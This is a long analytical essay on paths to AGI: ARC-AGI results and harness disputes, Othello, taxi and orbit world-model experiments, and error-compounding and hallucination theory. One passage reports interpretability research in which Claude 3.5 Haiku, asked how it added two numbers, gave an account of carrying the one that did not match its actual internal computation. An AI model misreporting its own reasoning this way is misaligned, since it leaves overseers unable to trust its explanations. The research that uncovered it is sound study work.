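Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, describes language models as "closed-scope" systems. He says they can do many of the tasks that people demonstrate on the internet. This range is so much wider than any one person's that it looks like generality. But a hundred years ago nobody could do many of those tasks, and people had to invent them without examples. He concludes that improving language models step by step isn't a practical route to human-level AI with any realistic amount of computing power, though he thinks a language model could be an important component of such a system.

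His own design is a software framework called *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023). Its central part is the Atomspace, a large network of linked statements in which a link can connect other links as well as things. According to *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021), Hyperon stores programs written in its own language, MeTTa, inside the Atomspace and uses them to change it.

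A delivery company might run on such a system. A language model reads a message from the council and adds the statement (closed AlderBridge) to the Atomspace, which already contains (crosses Route7 AlderBridge) and a rule that a route is blocked if it crosses a closed bridge. A logical process combines these entries and adds (blocked Route7). An evolutionary process then searches for another route by mutating and recombining candidate plans. Because the rule is also stored in the Atomspace, a learning process can amend it after finding that cyclists can still cross the bridge.

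Goertzel hopes that when one process gets stuck, the others will help it make progress. He calls this cognitive synergy. For example, a logical process may face thousands of possible inferences, and patterns that another process has found in past deliveries could be used to choose which ones to try.

Coordinating the methods is most of the problem, though combining them is an attractive way to address the weaknesses of each. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) acknowledges that OpenCog, Hyperon's predecessor, implemented each process in its own way, and that a common scheme for controlling them was still being added. Goertzel's proposal is also the hardest of the three to assess. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, has listed no Hyperon system on its main leaderboard since June 2026.

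### Puzzles that nobody has written about

The puzzle with mirrored shapes is a small version of a task from ARC-AGI, which Chollet introduced with his definition in 2019. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that a real task uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours and typically gives two to six examples. Objects may fall as if pulled by gravity in one task, while in another everything disappears except the largest shape.

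Chollet wanted a test that a system couldn't pass by remembering text. Each task has its own rule, contains no words and needs only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on tasks it keeps private. People find the tasks fairly easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the original version. In ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, every task was solved by at least two members of the public without training.

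ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases the score on action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs in a game it has never seen. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, used the median number of moves among those who completed it as the human baseline.

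This score counts moves in the new game but not the training before it, whereas the formula in Chollet's definition divides by all of a system's priors and experience. A model that had practised on a million similar games could get a perfect score without being an efficient learner in his sense. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises another problem, which is that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than intelligence in general.

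### From 3% to nearly everything

When Chollet co-founded ARC Prize in 2024, language models did poorly on his tasks. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet recalls him saying that these models were a dead end on the way to AGI, and that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years because other approaches were losing out on funding.

The scores have since risen very quickly. The table gives results from ARC Prize.

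| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% | – |
| Best model when ARC-AGI-3 appeared | March 2026 | – | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, one for each harness it was tested in. A harness is the ordinary program that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

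The dispute over these harnesses began with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the low score on this and argued that the model was much better than it looked. ARC Prize replied that using the same conditions for everyone makes the comparison fair, and it now publishes both kinds of result.

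A person playing the game doesn't forget their reasoning after every move, so the Provider Adapter score is probably a better guide to what Astra can do. But the Standard score is better for comparing models, and 62.7% is still a very large rise from 0.50% in under six months. ARC Prize lists the higher figure for Astra on its leaderboard, so the 100% for GPT-6.2 probably comes from the more generous setup too.

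Success on one version of ARC-AGI doesn't automatically carry over to the next. A DeepSeek model released in October 2026 scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar gap, though the discarded reasoning explains some of it.

### Did language models win, or did they become neurosymbolic?

The simplest reading of these results is that language models met a challenge designed by one of their critics. Nobody gave Astra a symbolic module for these games. With the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems solved, but acknowledges that the best models haven't.

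But "scaled language models" is a loose description of what won. o3 was already a large model, and later models had much more training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to reason. When an early version of o3 did well on the original ARC-AGI in December 2024, Chollet guessed that it was searching through programs written in natural language. ARC Prize (2025) credited that year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, tests it and uses the result to improve it. This resembles the search in the mirrored-shapes puzzle, except that a language model writes the candidates.

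Marcus draws a stronger conclusion. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that the leading companies were quietly adopting the approach he recommends. Astra provided a better example by writing notes in its own shorthand while playing. It wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", for instance, to plan a series of changes to two mechanisms. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called it "extraordinarily" vindicating to see an OpenAI product build and manipulate symbolic models of a world.

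The notes support Marcus's claim that explicit symbols help with hard problems. They count against the further claim that developers have to build the symbolic machinery in, because here a trained network produced the notation and worked with it. Marcus can answer that such a network still offers no guarantee, and he is right that the key unknown is how robust the ability is. Until that is known, the ability can't confirm his argument about reliability, which was his main reason for wanting symbols.

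His argument about harnesses has a similar weakness. In November 2026 he said that companies had been surrounding their models with traditional programming since late 2023, and that "everyone does it now, but nobody wants to admit it". To support this, Infobae cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose code leaked in March. The harness had more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

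That figure is weak evidence of which part does the thinking. Most of a web browser is ordinary code as well, and the column itself notes that a harness manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. Running a program the model has written is different, because the computer carries out the steps exactly. It is more useful to ask where the knowledge that solved the problem came from.

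ARC-AGI-3 offers some evidence on this view. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a general-purpose harness with memory and code execution that scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. A team of agents that wrote and revised an executable model of each game scored 38.1%. ARC Prize also built a harness with as much human intelligence as it could put in, and it scored 95.3%. So tools alone did little, and a high score can come from the people who wrote the harness. This is a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which contains no such help.

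In a separate test, the foundation also let Astra run code. While playing a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, one for combat, one for the guards' patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to what Chollet proposed, where a network suggests programs and observations are used to reject the bad ones, although the network in this test was descended from the language models he had called a dead end.

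Search without a language model has made some progress too. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time on each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The network had won with 24%, although that figure may come from a different set of tasks.

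These results are impressive for the money, though far below 95.8%, and they suggest that the two methods solve different puzzles. Cognizant's small network is evidence against the symbolic view, since it solved about 76% of the original public tasks without any training on text or symbolic search. But it solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, and its designers had built it around the layout of the grids, which supports the worry that a system can get good at these puzzles without becoming generally intelligent.

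Neither Marcus nor ARC Prize thinks Astra is AGI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus expects "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks. These cautions are reasonable, but they don't restore the earlier argument that language models would fail at ARC-AGI because they can't handle new problems.

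Goertzel counts a language model that calls other software as a language-model system, provided that the model coordinates the work. By that definition, the language model gets the credit for Astra's maze solver. Marcus would call the same system neurosymbolic. But if his label covers every model that writes code or keeps orderly notes, no future success of a language model could count against his view.

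## Does predicting text produce a model of the world?

The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for its maze game were models of a small world, and anyone could read them. It is harder to tell whether a network forms such models internally just from learning to predict text. Sutskever argues that text is a trace of the world, and if he is right, a network should form them. Patel told Sutton that language models seem to have the best world models anyone has built in AI, and Sutton questioned whether they have any. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term has no precise definition and that experiments have given mixed results. The lack of a definition partly explains the mixed results.

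### Four meanings of "world model"

The least demanding definition requires only an internal state that researchers can decode. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. Let $W$ be the state of a real living room, $z(W)$ the activations of the robot's network when its camera films that room, and $\varphi(W)$ the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a model of the room if there is a simple function $g$ for which

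$$g(z(W))=\varphi(W).$$

"Simple" usually means a weighted sum of the activations. Without that limit, $g$ could be complicated enough to work out the position by itself, so its success would not show that the network had done so.

Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can get the position directly from the camera image. A similar requirement could exclude some findings about language models. Tables of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear guide to countries and their capitals, so finding such a guide inside a language model may not show that the network computed anything beyond what the tables contain.

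A state can be decodable from a network without affecting the network's output. Similarly, a fuel gauge shows how much petrol is left, but moving the needle doesn't change how far the car can go. A stricter definition of a world model therefore requires the state to cause the output, so that editing it changes what the network predicts. An even stricter definition requires the model to still work when the situation changes, such as when there is a detour or a new task.

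LeCun and Sutton require a world model to predict the results of an agent's own actions, which is the term's usual meaning in reinforcement learning. Ha and Schmidhuber used it this way in *World Models* (2018), where a large network modelled the environment and a small one used that model to learn how to act. A survey with the same main title, *World Models* (2026), keeps this meaning and adds that the model need only reproduce what matters for prediction and control. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that the term has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks.

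Part of the dispute is therefore about what "world model" means. Li and colleagues deliberately leave actions out of their definition, so LeCun could accept every internal state that anyone has decoded and still deny that language models have world models. But experiments have tested two factual questions: whether editing a state changes the output, and whether a route planner can handle a detour.

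### A board inside a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied a network that predicted moves in the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

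The network, Othello-GPT, had the same design as a small language model. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as E3 and F4. The training data didn't show the board or indicate that E3 is next to E4. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of the possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the test games.

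They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the network's activations whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when applied to an untrained network. But no linear probe had an error rate below 20%, so the network's representation of the board did not seem simple by the usual test, which is whether a linear probe can decode it.

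*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why linear probes had been poor at recovering disc colour from Othello-GPT's activations. The model represents a disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, not by its colour. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, and no weighted sum of the activations can undo that switch. Linear probes trained to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

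Both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board. In 1,000 test positions, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Measured against the same edited board, its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors. In their version of the test, Nanda and colleagues averaged 0.10 errors just by adding a vector to the activations at each layer.

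*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats such edits as evidence that the board state causes the predictions, which seems right. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the first two senses.

The network has eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time through a game of up to 60 moves, as a person would. Later work on its neurons suggests that it uses many local rules instead. For example, if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs. This rule doesn't cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, in which case other rules have to outweigh it. Nanda and colleagues found that, from the middle of the game on, the network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board.

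### Taxis and detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether such a world model still works when the situation changes. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes through its 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a series of directions such as north or east. They trained one network on the shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets.

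The shortest-route network almost always gave a valid route for new pairs of start and destination, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal state 91% of the time.

The researchers then added detours. At each step, with some fixed probability, they replaced the network's next direction with a random legal one that still allowed the taxi to reach its destination. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

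| Chance of replacing each direction | Shortest-route network | Random-walk network |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The 69% score is about what one would expect if nearly every detour made the network fail. The shortest-route examples average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of replacement at each step, roughly two thirds of routes would contain no detour.

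Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the model's routes. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route made it necessary. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random mistakes at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction was much better, so occasional slips don't explain the false streets.

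The map shown in the paper came from the random-walk network, which handled detours best, so a network can find its way in most conditions even when its map is impossible. The comparison also suggests that next-token prediction didn't cause the other network's fragility. A third network, as large as the random-walk one but trained on shortest routes with slightly altered street lengths, also failed on detours. The main difference seems to be that random walks show what happens after a strange turn, which shortest routes hardly ever do.

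The result was the same in Othello. The network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced detours, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. People usually write with a purpose, so a text corpus is more like championship games than random ones. But people also write about wrong turns, failed experiments and accidents, so a language model's training data should include far more detours than the shortest-route network's did.

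### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained one with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Newton explained such orbits by a force,

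$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to output this force and then searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, one of which was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions, the search found Newton's law every time.

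However, the original task didn't require the network to work out any forces. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse, and Kepler described such ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A planet's mass also hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the network had little chance to learn about mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by providing two true force values from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it didn't find Newton's law either. Their result shows that a network can predict extremely well without finding the deepest explanation of the data, though it may still have had a good model of ellipses.

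Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the data was encoded. The orbit network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. Even after training, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token's representation had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents distance this poorly can't be expected to find a law that depends on it.

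Liu and colleagues therefore gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training examples, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they limited it to the most recent positions as well, it developed a representation of Newton's force. In their simplified orbits, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one:

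$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{\lVert\mathbf r_t\rVert^{3}}\,\Delta t^2.$$

Here $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $M$ is the sun's mass, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and the last term comes from the sun's gravity. A network that receives only two positions can't predict the next one by extending a long curve, so it needs some equivalent of the gravity term.

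This is good evidence that a general-purpose network can learn a physical law by prediction, with only modest hints from its designers. It is less encouraging for language models, because they break numbers into tokens and take in a very long context, and Liu and colleagues removed both of these features.

### Why a patchwork can pass

A collection of local rules can give the same answers as a true model wherever the rules work. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example, a version of Connect-4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. Players drop discs until the board is full, and a move is legal if the chosen column has room. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because full columns are rare.

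More generally, let $D$ be the set of cases the patchwork gets wrong. Its error rate is $P(D)$, the share of familiar cases that fall in $D$. When conditions change, its error rate becomes $Q(D)$, the share of new cases that fall in $D$. Training reduces $P(D)$ but does not directly reduce $Q(D)$. For the shortest-route taxi network, $P(D)$ was 1%, while $Q(D)$ was 92% when each direction had a 10% chance of being replaced.

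Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network trained on Othello to output the whole board. Its boards often contained mistakes, but they frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. That isn't enough to look further ahead, because two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later.

Even so, learning to predict moves helped the networks with a different task. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to tell which player had more discs on the board, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. A patchwork can therefore be quite useful for a new task without being a full model of the board.

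A patchwork of separate rules becomes less practical as the world being modelled grows, because each new kind of situation needs more rules. Othello-GPT had 25 million weights for a game in which about a thousand patterns determine every legal move, so it had room for a separate rule for each pattern. A large language model has far fewer weights per fact, which should favour general rules. But the world it models is also far bigger, and it can greatly lower its loss without learning the parts that people seldom write about.

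### What full-size models do

Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can produce an internal state that causes the output, but the taxi and orbit networks show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a model that carries over to new situations. We can't infer from these experiments how often large language models learn one that does. The networks tested had at most 1.5 billion weights, and each was trained on only one kind of sequence, while a large language model's corpus also contains street directories, accident reports and Newton's laws in words.

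In the taxi paper, Vafa and colleagues also tested full-size models with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the seating completely. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now an old model and predates the long training in step-by-step reasoning that current models receive.

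The orbit paper includes a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received a planet's position at 450 moments and the true force at 10 of them. They had to fill in the missing forces without being told that the values were forces. Most of their answers were poor. Anyone who suspected an inverse-square law could have calculated every missing value from one known value. That law was certainly in the models' training data, but they apparently failed to identify it here. Writing out hundreds of numbers is a clumsy test of understanding, though, and the results may not hold for 2026 models.

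Interpretability research also gives a mixed picture. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, its activations represented Texas as an intermediate step. The researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. Like the edited Othello boards, this is evidence that a fact the prompt doesn't mention helped cause the answer.

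But they also found a shortcut that led straight from Dallas to Austin. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, though, its answer described carrying the one, as taught in school. The tracing gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, so these examples may not be typical.

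Later that year, other researchers at Anthropic found that the same model tracks the number of characters in a line, which helps it predict where the line will break. Researchers have also found persona features in language models, which are internal states that influence the output. These internal states represent the page and the writer. They make it hard to maintain that language models contain only surface statistics, but they are not evidence that a model can predict what happens to a stack of plates when someone pulls out the bottom one.

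The evidence is thinner on space and physics. According to 蒋, Mitchell says that language models often go wrong when a user uploads a map and asks questions about it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence for 2026, since they show that a system built on a language model can learn what its own actions do in a new game. The program it wrote to check its predictions comes close to meeting Sutton's requirements for a world model. But Astra had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and it built that model in notes and code during the game, so its success doesn't show how much of the ability came from predicting text.

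### A test for both sides

A better test would need a world that no existing text describes. Researchers could invent a town with several thousand streets, canals and locks, and write a simulator for it. The simulator would generate delivery logs, diaries and complaints about flooded cellars, but never a map or a description of how the locks work. The researchers would then continue pretraining a large language model on these texts.

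The researchers would first ask about familiar routes and ordinary days, to confirm that the model had learned the texts. Then they would close bridges that had always been open, and open locks in combinations that had never occurred. The model would have to predict the new routes and water levels before seeing the simulator's output. It would also choose some actions itself and predict their results. It would have to do all this without code or written notes, so that it couldn't build its map while answering.

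For comparison, a second program would answer each question by copying the most similar case in the texts. The researchers would also look for the model's internal record of one bridge and edit it. If the network has a single map, the edit should change every route over the bridge, along with the delivery times and the diary of the baker who crosses it each morning.

If the language model stayed accurate after the closures, predicted the results of its own actions, and responded consistently to the edit, Sutton and LeCun would have to accept that predicting text can produce a world model in their sense. If the model was nearly perfect on familiar routes but no better than the copying program after a closure, and larger models and more text didn't narrow the gap, defenders would have to stop treating a low loss as evidence of a world model. If the model succeeded, LeCun might still argue that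 a street plan is easier to describe in words than the behaviour of water, so the researchers should report the route and water-level scores separately.

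## Are the errors a permanent result of training on text?

A network could have an accurate map of a town and still give bad directions, because one slip can ruin a long route. LeCun's argument that errors multiply is about slips of this kind. If he is right, long answers from language models will be unreliable however much information the models contain.

### Errors that multiply

Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that these errors are independent. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

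$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.01$, the chance of a correct answer is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that this chance halves about every 70 tokens, and that lowering $e$ to 0.001 only stretches the interval to about 700. The newspaper Financial Express repeated the argument in a May 2026 article on LeCun's company. LeCun himself was more careful in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), calling independence "a very strong assumption". The formula also assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong and that an answer never recovers from an error.

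Some tokens are more likely to be wrong than others. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. Grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. If each token in that 9% had a 1% chance of being wrong and the others had none, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 40% of the time. But as long as the share of risky tokens stays fixed, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower decline by assuming that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, since even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. That is plausible for an essay but less so for a large program, where every new function can contain a bug. They acknowledge that nobody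 has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

Errors aren't independent either. If 2% of answers have half their tokens wrong and the others have none, the average error rate is still 1%, but 98% of answers are correct at any length. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives some evidence that errors cluster this way. Two models often got the last digit of a product wrong when they wrote out the whole number, but did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. Those digits shouldn't matter, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied. One possible explanation in the paper is that a model that has written a wrong digit continues as if its task were to write wrong digits. We would expect this if the model imitates a mixture of careful and careless writers.

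Clustering leaves more answers free of errors, but it makes the bad ones worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple model in which every earlier error raises the chance of another. If the first step fails with probability $\bar q$, then step $t$ fails with probability

$$q_t\approx\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the effect. With $\bar q=1\%$ and $c=0.01$, the chance of failure at step 100 is 2.7%. The paper doesn't fit these numbers to data, so the formula shows how errors could spread and not how often they do.

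A mismatch between training and use makes errors more likely. In pretraining, the model continues text from the corpus, but in use it continues its own text, mistakes included. Researchers call this exposure bias, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats it as separate from the limits that apply however a model produces its output. Reinforcement learning should reduce the mismatch, because the model then trains on its own attempts.

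### Checking and backtracking

The assumption that an answer never recovers from an error matters most. In LeCun's formula, an error is a token after which no correct answer is possible. If a model gives Australia's capital as "Sydney" and then corrects itself to "Canberra", the first answer was wrong but not an error in this sense. So $e$ may be far smaller than the rate at which a model writes something false. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly objects that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

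*Faith and Fate* (2023), which other papers often cite in support of LeCun's argument, contains a calculation that shows how much recovery matters. Let $s_n$ be the probability that the work is on track after $n$ steps. Each step goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and work that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $c$ per step. Then

$$s_n=(1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1}+c\,(1-s_{n-1}),$$

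which approaches $c/(c+\epsilon)$. If $\epsilon$ is 1% and nothing ever recovers, the chance of success falls to zero. If $c$ is 10%, it levels off at 91%, however long the task. The paper presents this as an upper limit, with $c$ as the chance of a lucky recovery. An agent that runs its code and reads the error message recovers on purpose, so its $c$ could be much higher. But the calculation only counts whether the work is right at the end. That suits a program better than an encyclopedia article, where every sentence has to be true.

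Checking each step also makes a correct result more likely. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one wrong 5% of the time, it finishes the task correctly 0.6% of the time without checks. If a checker catches nine out of ten wrong steps and makes the model redo them, the chance rises to 59%. At 1,000 steps, it falls back to 0.5%. An imperfect checker therefore only delays the decline, while a perfect one, such as AlphaProof's proof checker, would prevent it.

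Arbuzov and colleagues report results of this kind from older models. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4's success rate rose from 4% to 74% when a program let it explore several partial solutions and abandon the bad ones. In another experiment, researchers had a model solve each of a set of school mathematics problems many times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points. This kind of voting works when the attempts fail in different ways, but it doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, because then most of the attempts are wrong.

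An example from Kalai and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the formula. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spells out the word letter by letter and reliably finds one D. Its reasoning runs to several hundred tokens. If each token had a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, 300 tokens would lead to a correct answer only 5% of the time.

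*Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) derives the opposite result, that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. The two findings are compatible if one compares different problems and the other compares attempts at the same problem. Problems that need more steps are harder, but taking more steps on the same problem can still help. LeCun's complaint that reasoning in text is inefficient is much weaker than the claim that long answers must fail.

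### Facts that appear only once

Even a model that corrected all its mistakes would have to say something when a user asked for a birthday it had never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model makes some errors on such questions even if its training text contains no false statements.

Their proof compares writing with a quiz. Take true statements from the corpus, mix in an equal number of plausible false ones chosen at random, and try to tell them apart. A language model can take this quiz. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{quiz}}$ is the share of the quiz it gets wrong, the share of false statements it generates is at least

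$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{quiz}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

Here $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the difference between the model's total probability for the statements above the threshold and the corpus's total probability for the same statements.

The proof has two cases. If the model accepts a false statement in the quiz, it generates that statement with probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. If it rejects true statements, the statements below that threshold have some total probability in the corpus, and a calibrated model must give them the same total. True statements can account for at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of this total, so the rest goes to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half the quiz.

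For birthdays, $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is tiny, because there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold.

The quiz is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20% of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears only once. That share estimates how often the next birthday will belong to someone whose birthday the corpus has never mentioned, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model can only guess at birthdays it has never seen, so we would expect it to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. The exact theorem subtracts a correction for small samples. The correction is 1.5 percentage points with 100 million examples but 12 points with a million, which lowers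 the guaranteed minimum error rate to about 8%.

A system that produced whole answers at once would make the same errors if developers trained it to match the same distribution. Predicting one token at a time, which is LeCun's main complaint about language models, is therefore not the cause of these errors.

*Innovation* (2026) criticizes the framework in which Kalai and Vempala first proved a version of this result for having no notion of truth beyond the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even a new theorem it has just proved. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem because its valid statements can include truths missing from the corpus. But it still assumes that every plausible statement is either valid or an error, which works better for facts like birthdays than for history or medical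 advice.

### Saying "I don't know"

The theorem applies to calibrated models, and a model doesn't have to be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

A base model that matches its corpus will say "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears there, and people who don't know a stranger's birthday rarely write about it. Post-training can make a model say "I don't know" far more often, but it can also make the model overconfident. On multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model's probabilities matched how often its answers were right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

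Models often have some of the information they would need to abstain. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's activations helped to predict whether its answer was correct. But they also discuss theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. A cautious assistant will therefore sometimes refuse a question it could have answered.

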